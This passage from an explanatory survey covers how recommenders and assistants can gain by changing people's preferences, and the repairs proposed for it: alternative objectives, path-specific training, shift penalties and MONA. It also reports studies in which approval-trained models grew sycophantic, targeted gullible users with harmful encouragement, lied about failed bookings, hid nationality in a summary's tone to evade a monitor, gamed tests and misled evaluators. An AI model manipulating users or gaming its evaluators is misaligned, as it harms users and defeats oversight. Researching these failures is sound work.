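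Suppose that Bob, once converted, stays a conspiracy theorist for good. The recommender then gets a reward of 100 per step from him, compared with 10 from his natural self. It loses 110 at the first step by getting −100 instead of 10, but gains 90 at each later step, which makes up for the loss within two further steps. Influence is therefore worthwhile at a horizon of three, as before. The original Bob does not fit the theorem's conditions, because he recovers when the recommender stops influencing him, but the total reward is the same because the recommender never stops. If the gain were only 1 per step and the initial loss 10,000, influence would need a horizon of about 10,000 steps to increase total reward.

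The condition concerns only how the two selves score what happens to them, so a tutor that gives a child a lasting love of reading could meet it just as Bob's recommender could. The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition for a simple kind of process, so it doesn't show how often real people can be made reliably easier to please.

### Three effects of the horizon

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether to make systems short-sighted. Some recommended it to prevent systems from influencing human preferences, while others gave examples of systems that look only one step ahead and still have an incentive to influence them. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of how far ahead a system looks.

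The training horizon limits which kinds of influence a system can learn. If it takes ten conversations to talk someone out of a belief, a system trained on single conversations can never carry out that plan during training, so it cannot learn that the plan earns reward. A longer horizon allows longer plans as well as the shorter ones.

The horizon also determines whether a possible form of influence is worthwhile for the system. The recommender can convert Bob in one step, but with a horizon of two it has no incentive to. Influence often takes time that the system could have used to earn reward directly, and with a short horizon the later gains may arrive too late to count.

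Finally, a system with a short planning horizon can overlook later losses from influence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets more engagement now, but readers become disillusioned and engage less later. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an ordinary article gives a reward of 2, the first clickbait article gives 3, and everything after it gives 1. A recommender that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, for a total of 12 over ten steps. Ten ordinary articles would have given 20. A recommender that looks two steps ahead and replans at each step always chooses the ordinary article, because 2 + 3 is more than 3 + 1. At each step it plans to publish clickbait next, then replans and puts it off again. If it planned for the tenth step as the last, it would publish clickbait there, because there would be no later engagement to lose.

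According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tried longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to reveal the drawbacks of clickbait may also be long enough for a recommender to learn to make viewers addicted. They present this as a hypothetical and say that researchers have not yet established whether current recommenders learn such harmful strategies.

Lengthening the horizon can create an incentive for one form of influence and then remove it. In one of their constructed examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, with the reward falling by 1 at each later step and eventually turning negative. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and doing nothing totals 5. Over six, influence leads by 10 to 6. It stays ahead through a horizon of fifteen, then falls behind at sixteen, by 15 to 16.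 A developer who tested this system at horizons of three and thirty steps would find no incentive at either.

Developers may also misjudge a system's horizon. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the viewer's whole session will last if it shows that video. It plans only one choice ahead, but the session's length also depends on later videos, and the developers retrain the predictor on sessions that the previous version produced. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this cycle amounts to a standard reinforcement learning method. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges on the policy that is best for the whole session. They add that in practice accurate predictions are hard to make and viewers' habits shift, which may weaken the effect.

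### Correct beliefs do not remove the gain

Suppose Ines's assistant already knows that she prefers soup, so it has nothing to learn. Soup is worth 6 to her every evening and lasagne 0, but a week of lasagne every evening would make her prefer lasagne, which would then be worth 10. Under the real-time objective, the assistant gives up 42 in that week and gains 4 on every evening after it. If it plans for 18 evenings or more, it scores higher by first serving her a week of dinners she doesn't want.

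This assistant scores the dinner at 10 and Ines agrees, so no mistaken belief is involved. The assistant that took answers at face value also scored a dinner at 10, but Ines got 5 from it on average. If this assistant asks her plainly on the eighth evening what she would like, she truthfully says lasagne.

The earlier result, that an assistant's expected posterior equals its prior, still holds here, but it covers less. It applies to beliefs about a preference that the question leaves as it was. The assistant's belief about what Ines will prefer after an action a is

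P(θ′ | a) = Σ P(θ′ | θ, a) P(θ)

where the sum runs over her possible present preferences. The assistant chooses a, so it can choose an action that makes a convenient θ′ more probable. Better knowledge of Ines makes matters worse, since it tells the assistant which actions would work. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that yields whatever Ines currently prefers is riggable, even if every reading of her preference is accurate.

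The original assistance game has no rule for this case because it keeps θ fixed, so a designer who lets θ change has to choose one. If the assistant scored every dinner by the preferences Ines began with, it would gain nothing from the week of lasagne. But Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, including that one, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

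### Guarantees for an assistant whose user changes

Ines's tastes can also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as the weather or a new job. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance game of T rounds in which the human's preference may be different in every round. As in the original game, only the human knows her preference, and the two share one reward. The reward lies between 0 and 1, and the assistant observes it after responding to her action. They start without an agreed code, so the assistant has to learn what her actions mean while it is already responding to them.

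The paper measures success by *assistance regret*, which is α times the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would have earned, minus the total that the two players actually earned. One policy in the pair maps her preferences to her actions, and the other maps her actions to the assistant's.

The positive result assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. The sequence can follow any pattern, but the players cannot affect it. If both players follow the paper's algorithms, their regret for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the best fixed pair would average 0.9 per round, the players can expect to average at least about 0.57 in the long run. If they agree beforehand on a code she can use to announce a change of plan, the regret grows only with the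 square root of T.

The factor of 0.63 comes from the difficulty of the computation. Suppose Ines can press one of three buttons and the assistant links one dinner to each. The best fixed arrangement is the three dinners that together suit as many of her moods as possible. Finding them is a version of the maximum coverage problem, in which guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) of the best answer is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to prove that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a larger α, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

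Their algorithm for the human uses her past preferences to find good pairs of policies and rarely switches between pairs. The assistant runs a separate learner for each of her possible actions, so it can catch up after each switch. The guarantee thus depends on the person following a demanding procedure, which few people would do when choosing dinner.

The paper also proves a negative result for what it calls the adaptive setting, in which an opponent called nature picks each new preference after seeing everything that has happened so far, and picks it to make the human and the assistant fail. Suppose there are three possible preferences and the human can send two signals. The two players earn 1 when the assistant identifies the preference correctly and 0 otherwise. To identify a preference more than half the time, the assistant must read some signal as that preference more than half the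 time, and it can read each signal that way for only one preference. With two signals, the assistant therefore identifies at least one of the three preferences half the time or less. Nature picks that preference in every round, so the players average at most 1/2. In hindsight, some fixed pair of policies would have identified the two most frequent preferences every time and averaged at least 2/3. The regret is therefore at least T/6 over T rounds, however much the players learn.

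This bound is measured against the full score of the best pair, whereas the positive result guarantees only 63 per cent of that score. With three preferences, 63 per cent of 2/3 is about 0.42, which is below 1/2, so the proof does not rule out the weaker guarantee. With five preferences and four signals, the proof narrowly rules out that guarantee, because 63 per cent of 4/5 is about 0.506.

Neither result fits an assistant that can change its user's tastes. The positive result assumes that preferences are fixed before play, which rules out influence. In the negative result, preferences respond to what the players do, but only in the most hostile way possible. Ines's liking for lasagne would respond fairly predictably to her dinners, and an assistant could learn to exploit that.

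A low assistance regret would not show that a system had left a person's preferences alone, because the measure takes the sequence of preferences as given. Suppose the recommender converts Bob at the first step and shows him conspiracy theories from then on. Given the preferences Bob went on to have, the best rule in hindsight would have done nothing at the first step and shown him conspiracy theories at every later one. The recommender's regret therefore stays at 110, in the units of Bob's scores, however long it continues. Counting the conversion against the recommender would require asking what Bob would have preferred under a different policy, as Carroll and colleagues do when they compare with doing nothing.

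## Objectives and training rules meant to remove the reason to influence

The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare differ mainly in whether they score Ines's dinners by the preferences she has tonight, had in January, or will have by summer. In the table, θ₀ is a person's preferences at the start, θₜ is her preferences at step t, and θ_H is her final preferences.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Influence it removes | How it fails |
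|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Total reward, using θₜ at each step | None | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final | Total reward, using θ_H for every step | None | The system can win her over by any means, because her earlier objections no longer count |
| Initial | Total reward, using θ₀ for every step | Changing her so that she gives higher scores | It locks in her starting preferences and can still change her as a by-product |
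| Natural-shift | Total reward, using at each step the preferences she would have had if the system had done nothing | Changing her so that she gives higher scores | It gives up on helping her to develop further than she would alone, and can still change her as a by-product |
| Constrained | Real-time reward, but only with policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would under inaction | All influence | Inaction is often the only policy left |
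| Myopic | The next step's reward only | Influence that pays off later | Influence that pays off at once remains, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | Total reward, using one θ* that the designer picks | Changing her so that she gives higher scores | The designer has to know the right θ*, and the system can still move her away from it |
| Unambiguously desirable | A policy that every version of her rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | Influence that any version of her would reject | Inaction is often the only policy left |

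The final-reward objective makes sense because people often judge an experience more accurately once it is over. But the recommender also influences the person who judges. With Bob, its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even if it has only one step. Showing him a conspiracy theory earns a reward of 100, because he is already a conspiracy theorist when he judges that step, while doing nothing earns 10.

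Initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the policy that maximizes it is to show him conspiracy theories forever and convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In another of their examples, developers fit a therapy chatbot's reward model to a user, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie was about to question them. Retraining it periodically might not help, since a person in this position may just repeat the preferences he already has.

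Under the natural-shift objective, the outcome is milder if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist. Left alone, he would recover after one step, so the recommender shows him one conspiracy theory, which his preferences at that moment score at 100, and then stops. The constrained objective rules out even that one theory, because showing it would delay his recovery by a step. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under the constrained objective.

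The unambiguously desirable objective permits influence, but only if no version of the person would object. A policy π passes if, for every θ that the person could come to have,

E[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | π] ≥ E[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | π_noop]

Suppose the assistant could give Ines cooking lessons that would make her fond of vegetables. It may give them if both the Ines who dislikes vegetables and the Ines who likes them prefer having the lessons. But the test covers every preference the system could bring about, including ones it would never choose to bring about. If the assistant could also turn Ines into someone who detests cooking, the lessons would need that Ines's approval too. A more capable system could bring about more versions of a person and would have to satisfy all of them. Only inaction passes the test for Bob and Diana. Natural Bob objects to conspiracy theories, and tired Diana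 objects to the nudge, so she stays on the couch.

### The reluctant poet

No later change in the person can raise the initial objective's score, but this is not enough to make the objective safe. Carroll and colleagues show why with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and score each step of it at −10.

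Suppose that Derek, while he still has his ambition, scores each step at 10 if the assistant encourages him and 0 if it leaves him alone. Over ten steps, the initial objective gives constant encouragement 100 and inaction 0, so the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. By the scores Derek gives at the time, the first step is worth 10 and each of the other nine is worth −10, for a total of −80. Even if he scored the poet's life at −1,000 a step, the assistant would do the same, because the initial objective leaves out the poet's scores. The natural-shift objective also gives encouragement 100. If left alone, Derek would have kept his ambition, so this objective uses the ambitious Derek's scores for every step.

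The assistant gets no reward for changing Derek's preferences. It changes them by giving him the life he asked for. Removing the reward for changing someone's preferences therefore does not guarantee that the system will leave them unchanged.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

Causal diagrams make this distinction precise. A *causal influence diagram* is a graph with separate kinds of node for the system's decisions, its utility (the quantity it maximises), and everything else that matters. An arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

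Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, a system has one over a variable if it can affect the variable and the variable affects its reward. For a single decision D, made with information pa, there is such an incentive over X if some alternative decision d satisfies, for every optimal policy π*,

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

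The right-hand side is the expected utility under π*. The left-hand side is the expected utility if X alone took the value it would have had under d, while the actual decision stayed the same.

Suppose a recommender chooses between a political post, which makes the reader angry, and an apolitical post, which leaves her calm. In this made-up example, she clicks on the political post 60 per cent of the time if she is angry and 30 per cent if she is calm, and on the apolitical post 40 per cent of the time. The best choice is the political post, worth 0.6 clicks. The same post would be worth 0.3 clicks if the reader stayed calm, as she would have after the apolitical post. Because these values differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over her mood.

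Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits such an incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. Even with such a path, only some choices of numbers create the incentive, and the diagram does not show how strong it is. An earlier version of the method, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), counted any variable that the system would gain from setting at will, including things it could never bring about. For example, a recommender might earn more from a reader who had always been angry, but it cannot change her past. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) corrected the definition to exclude such cases.

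### Which arrow each repair cuts

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, diagram an agent whose reward comes from a model trained on human feedback. The agent's action affects the state of the world, and the person's feedback depends on the action, the state and her hidden preferences. The feedback trains the reward model, which scores later states. No arrow leads into her preferences, so in this diagram they cannot change.

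Describing Ines requires adding an arrow to the diagram, from the assistant's action to her preferences. The diagram then has three main paths from a dinner to the assistant's reward. The intended one runs through the state of the world, which includes what Ines has eaten and how healthy she is. Another runs from the assistant's action straight to her feedback, for example when the assistant serves the dinner with a flattering message. The third runs from the dinner to her preferences, then to her feedback, and finally to the reward, as with a week of lasagne.

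The assistance game cuts the arrow from feedback to reward, so flattery earns nothing, but the week of lasagne still pays if her current preferences do the scoring. Using a frozen copy of her original preferences cuts the arrow from her changed preferences to the reward. Everitt and colleagues propose this for recommenders in *Agent Incentives*, where the reward is the number of clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. The model has to predict what the original user would click on, without the effect of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict clicks on each post as if the user saw it alone. The natural-shift objective cuts the arrow from the dinner to her preferences, because it puts in the preferences she would have had anyway. Myopic training cuts every arrow from tonight's dinner to later rewards, and leaves the path through tonight's feedback. (For a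 predictor whose forecasts can make themselves true, the corresponding repair takes the reward from a case in which nobody reads the answer.)

These repairs remove arrows only from the calculation that trains the assistant. In Ines's kitchen, dinners still change her tastes.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method for this kind of cutting. The designer first identifies the *delicate* parts of the world, those that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. Political beliefs are an example, since there may be no acceptable way to rank them. She then picks a default action or policy that she trusts and estimates how the delicate part would develop under it. She scores each candidate action by simulating its effects on everything else as usual, while the delicate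 part follows its default course. The system maximises U(π, a, Z_ā), where a is the candidate action, π the policy it will follow afterwards, and Z_ā the course of the delicate state under the default action ā.

Suppose Ines's taste is delicate and the default is her current menu, under which she keeps preferring soup. Lasagne then scores 0 every evening, even after the first week, and soup scores 6, so the assistant serves soup.

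The designer can estimate the delicate state's default course by simulating the default policy, applying a rule of thumb for how the state usually drifts, or assuming that it stays as it is now. The estimate must not depend on the system's own action, even indirectly, or the incentive to influence the state returns.

In a small test world, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into the river without penalty. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as if he were still on the path, so it takes the long route. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that takes a random action 10 per cent of the time. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short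 route, and it averaged 1.43. They consider this responsiveness to accidental changes useful in many cases. By the same logic, if a lentil shortage happened to give Ines a taste for lasagne, the assistant would then serve lasagne, whereas one using the initial objective would keep serving soup.

The recipe makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested a case where this condition fails, using a simulated recommender from Krueger and colleagues with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and an outer loop regularly replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. The path-specific version changed only the outer loop's score, which it computed as if users' preferences had followed their default course. All three ways of estimating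 that course slowed the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which changes their preferences whether or not the recommender gains by it.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a fix from Krueger and colleagues that moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step. This initially slowed preference drift by slowing learning, but the recommenders eventually became more accurate and preferences drifted further.

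Other difficulties would matter outside a simulation. When there is more than one step, experiments alone cannot measure a path-specific effect, so the designer needs a simulator or strong assumptions. She also has to observe the delicate state, which is hard when that state is a belief. Finally, she has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

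Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that works out which action would be best in a deliberately altered model of the world, then takes that action in the real one. In one design, people can revise the agent's reward function through an input terminal, and the altered model suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those revisions.

### Penalising the shift

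A designer can also let the system take preference changes into account but penalize it for causing them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues train a model on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The model predicts how the same people's preferences would develop under a different recommender before that recommender is deployed. The predictions rely on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

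They then compare the predicted preferences with shifts they are willing to treat as safe. They use two: the preferences people start with, and the preferences they would develop under random recommendations, as a stand-in for having no recommender. The penalty is the amount by which the changed user rates the items she chose above what her "safe" self would have given the same items. After rescaling, the objective at each step becomes

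r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜ^rnd)

where uₜ stands for the user's current preferences, u₀ for her initial ones, uₜ^rnd for those she would have had under random recommendations, and r for how much the given preferences value the item she chose. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how strong the penalty is. With both at 1, the system in effect maximises the average score of three versions of the same person.

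If nobody changes Ines, all three versions of her give soup 6. After a week of lasagne, the converted Ines would give lasagne 10 and the other two would give it 0, an average of about 3.3, while soup would average 4. Both averages are below 6, so the assistant has no reason to convert her. But if the converted Ines scored lasagne above 18, the average would pass 6, and converting her would give a higher total over a long enough horizon. A large enough gain can therefore outweigh a penalty on influence. A path-specific objective would give lasagne 0 however much the converted Ines enjoyed it.

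Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the users' current preferences without the penalty and 5.28 with it, about 30 per cent less. The penalty raised the score from −0.08 to 6.21 by their initial preferences, and from −1.09 to 4.57 by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalised system was trained to maximise that sum, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked and is not independent evidence that users were better off.

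The simulation's designers also made the problem more likely to appear. They made users' choices more predictable when users held certain preferences, so a recommender would gain by shifting people towards those preferences. In a version closer to practice, the developers did not know how users change and trained on a learned model of users instead. Under the learned model, the unpenalised system scored 7.17 in total, when its true score was 3.36. The penalised system still scored higher under that model, so a developer relying on it would have chosen correctly but underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised system.

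### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Myopic training removes the incentive for slow influence, but it also removes the incentive to plan ahead for good reasons. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, that tries to restore the planning through an overseer's judgement. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the discounted rewards that follow. MONA credits it with its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must not base that score on how the action turned out.

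In Ines's case, her doctor might rate each dinner by how well it would serve her in the long run. The assistant would then get no reward for her later enjoyment, so it would gain from serving seven evenings of unwanted lasagne only if the doctor thought this was a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that, at each step, an ordinary agent can have a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, the agent can have one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by making the overseer easier to please later.

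Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score was high while its code did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA-trained model had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

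In another setting, a language model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. In the simulated data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which was more negative for some applicants than for others with identical finances. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decision, and the model did about as well as it could without that information. In the third setting, a grid world, an agent trained over a long horizon learned to block a camera so that it could score twice, while the fully myopic agent did not learn to do this.

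The rule against using real outcomes mattered in the loan setting. When Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision, the summaries soon began to encode nationality again. This happened because the frozen model's decisions responded to the tone of the summaries.

All three settings involve an agent exploiting its evaluation or its own later steps, and none includes a person whose preferences the agent could change. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not help when a single action earns undeserved approval, as when a chatbot tells a user what she already believes. This is the most relevant limitation for Ines's assistant. MONA may also reduce performance. They doubt that it could have produced move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts at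 the time. In 2025 they did not recommend using MONA for the systems of the day.

### Whether influence should ever be the aim

These repairs reflect a disagreement about whether to remove the reason to influence altogether. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) would rather a system had no systematic incentive to change people's preferences than an incentive to give them the right ones. They argue that nobody is in a good position to specify which preferences users ought to have, and that building such a ranking into a product may be unethical. On this view, it is acceptable to make a system less useful to avoid having to decide which preferences are right.

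Carroll and colleagues (2024) reply that a system's purpose is sometimes to influence people for the better. A tutor that left a pupil's interests unchanged would be a poor tutor, and people go to a therapist in order to change. Choosing not to act also has consequences, as when Charlie keeps his unhealthy thought patterns. They think that designers will have to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate, and that leaving preference change out of the model only hides that judgement. Philosophers still disagree about what makes a change of values legitimate, but people help friends whose wishes change without having settled the theory.

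The case for removing the incentive to influence people is stronger when whoever decides which influence is beneficial stands to gain from the decision. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies often build these systems under economic pressures that conflict with users' well-being. If a company allows its system any influence the company considers beneficial, it has a commercial reason to judge a great deal of influence beneficial. A rule that forbids the system to gain from changing people at all would make that mistake harder.

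Removing the incentive still requires moral judgement. Someone has to decide that Ines's taste is delicate and her loyalty to the service is not, and to choose the default course that her taste would otherwise have followed. An assistant with no incentive to change Ines's tastes could also change them by accident every week, and nobody would know unless someone measured the change, as the shift penalty requires.

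One partial answer is to ask people about the change itself. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person can score outcomes but cannot directly score a move from one set of preferences to another, and they suggest that allowing this might capture legitimacy better. Ines could then tell her assistant that she would like to lose her taste for sweets but would not like to be talked out of the diet, and the assistant could help with the first change and avoid causing the second. The timing of the question would matter, though. After his conversion, Bob would presumably approve of having become a conspiracy theorist, so a system could get his permission by waiting until then to ask.

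## What happens when systems are trained on human approval

Most of the evidence that trained systems pursue an incentive to influence people comes from language models that developers reward for human approval. Their reward is the thumbs-up itself, or a prediction of it, so they resemble the version of Ines's assistant trained directly on her ratings rather than an assistance-game agent.

The experiments can therefore test the theory's prediction that a system scored on feedback will steer that feedback if it can. They cannot test whether an agent that is uncertain about the human's objective and has a good model of people would avoid asking a leading question, because nobody in these studies built one. A manipulative chatbot is evidence against rewarding approval, but it is not evidence against the assistance game or evidence that an assistance-game agent would have behaved better.

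### How ratings turn into agreement

The standard way to train on approval is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The best-studied side effect is *sycophancy*, a tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they conflict with the facts or sound judgement.

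Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this training makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here π_base is the model before this training, r is the learned reward, β sets how hard the training pushes towards high reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

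Suppose Ines writes that honey doesn't count as sugar, and the base model agrees 30 per cent of the time and otherwise corrects her. These numbers are invented. If raters tend to like agreement, the reward might be 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. Agreement then rises to 54 per cent at β = 1 and 76 per cent at β = 2. If the reward favoured correction by the same margin, agreement would fall to 14 per cent at β = 1.

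Training changes the frequency of any yes-or-no property of an answer by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the property's frequency in the base model, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over answers that have the property, and m₀ is the average over answers that don't. When the base model has firm knowledge, its answers rarely vary, so p(1 − p) is small and training has little to amplify. If the base model agreed with Ines about honey only 1 per cent of the time, the same reward at β = 1 would raise that to less than 3 per cent.

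Training can make a model agree more even when agreeing answers have a lower average reward. Suppose correcting answers always score 1, and agreeing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred, which is so charming that it scores 10. Agreeing answers then average only 0.1. At β = 0.1 training makes the model agree less, but at β = 1 the rare charming answers account for most of m₁ and the model agrees far more. A developer who tried only low values of β would see sycophancy fall. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for a system that drafts several answers and releases the one with the highest reward. In the honey example, choosing from four drafts would produce an agreeing answer 76 per cent of the time.

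Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. In the honey example the penalty would be 1, which would leave the original 30 per cent in place. The developer would also need a reliable way to recognise agreement.

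This mechanism only reweights answers that the base model could already give. Ines need not change at all.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for behaviour worse than agreement. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and collected new conversations with the updated model. They stopped when ratings levelled off.

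| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and likes to be supported | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | Cannot see that the booking tool has failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | To claim that the booking went through, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and enjoys it if she does | To play down the drawbacks, so that she is more likely to try it |
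| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also developed in larger models from another family, Google's Gemma-2, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The settings differ in what the model changes. The therapy-talk user already wants the drink, so the model changes only the rating. The booking user ends up with a false belief. The action-advice user does something she might not have done, and her enjoyment then raises her ratings of later replies. In none of the settings can the user come to want something new over time. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour feedback *gaming*, because the model exploits a fault in how users give ratings, and they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to preferences.

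Another experiment used a version of therapy talk in which only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their profiles and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even in versions that did not tell the model these users were gullible.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a developer might miss this. Suppose everyone rates honest advice 7, while harmful encouragement is rated 9 by the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible to it and 3 by everyone else. The average rating is 7 if everyone gets honest advice and 3.12 if everyone gets encouragement. If only the susceptible users get encouragement and the rest get honest advice, the average is 7.04. This is the highest of the three, but a gain of 0.04 would be hard to notice in a chart of average satisfaction.

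The researchers then tried two kinds of safeguard. The first mixed standard safety data into the training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. The second used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to identify and remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, although none of the four versions they compared was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"), which is harder to detect.

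The judge removed a large share of the conversations in most settings, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The judge could identify the trained model's behaviour as harmful in therapy talk and political questions, but it often failed to do so for the subtler steering in the other two settings.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training. These tests do not include the kind of user who triggers the behaviour. When only 2 per cent of therapy-talk users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference from the original model.

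The study's main weakness is its simulated users. The booking tool always fails, and the action-advice users have a good time whenever they do the harmful thing, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real people rate chatbots this way. Testing that would have meant repeatedly deploying manipulative models to real users, which they considered costly and ethically doubtful. They pointed instead to a study with real people that another group had just finished.

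### Convincing people of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at looking right without making it right more often. In one task, a model built on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

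For the passages, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of arguments about such passages and one to general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check code with a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about the passages, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew which outputs came from the trained model.

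Correctness barely improved in any setting, but human approval rose and people made more mistakes.

| | Passages, specific reward model | Passages, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

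An error rate of 58.5 per cent on a yes-or-no judgement is worse than chance. The trained models fabricated convincing statistics, picked out misleading quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators put in as much effort as before, and slightly more when judging programs. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did hardly better than chance on these models.

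For a while other researchers cited the study as a natural example of misalignment. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code. (Carroll also co-wrote the study of simulated users.) They found that the training code cut the passages to a few hundred words, so in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have known the right answer. The reward model never saw the passage. Neither model had much chance of learning which answers were correct, but both could still learn which sounded persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

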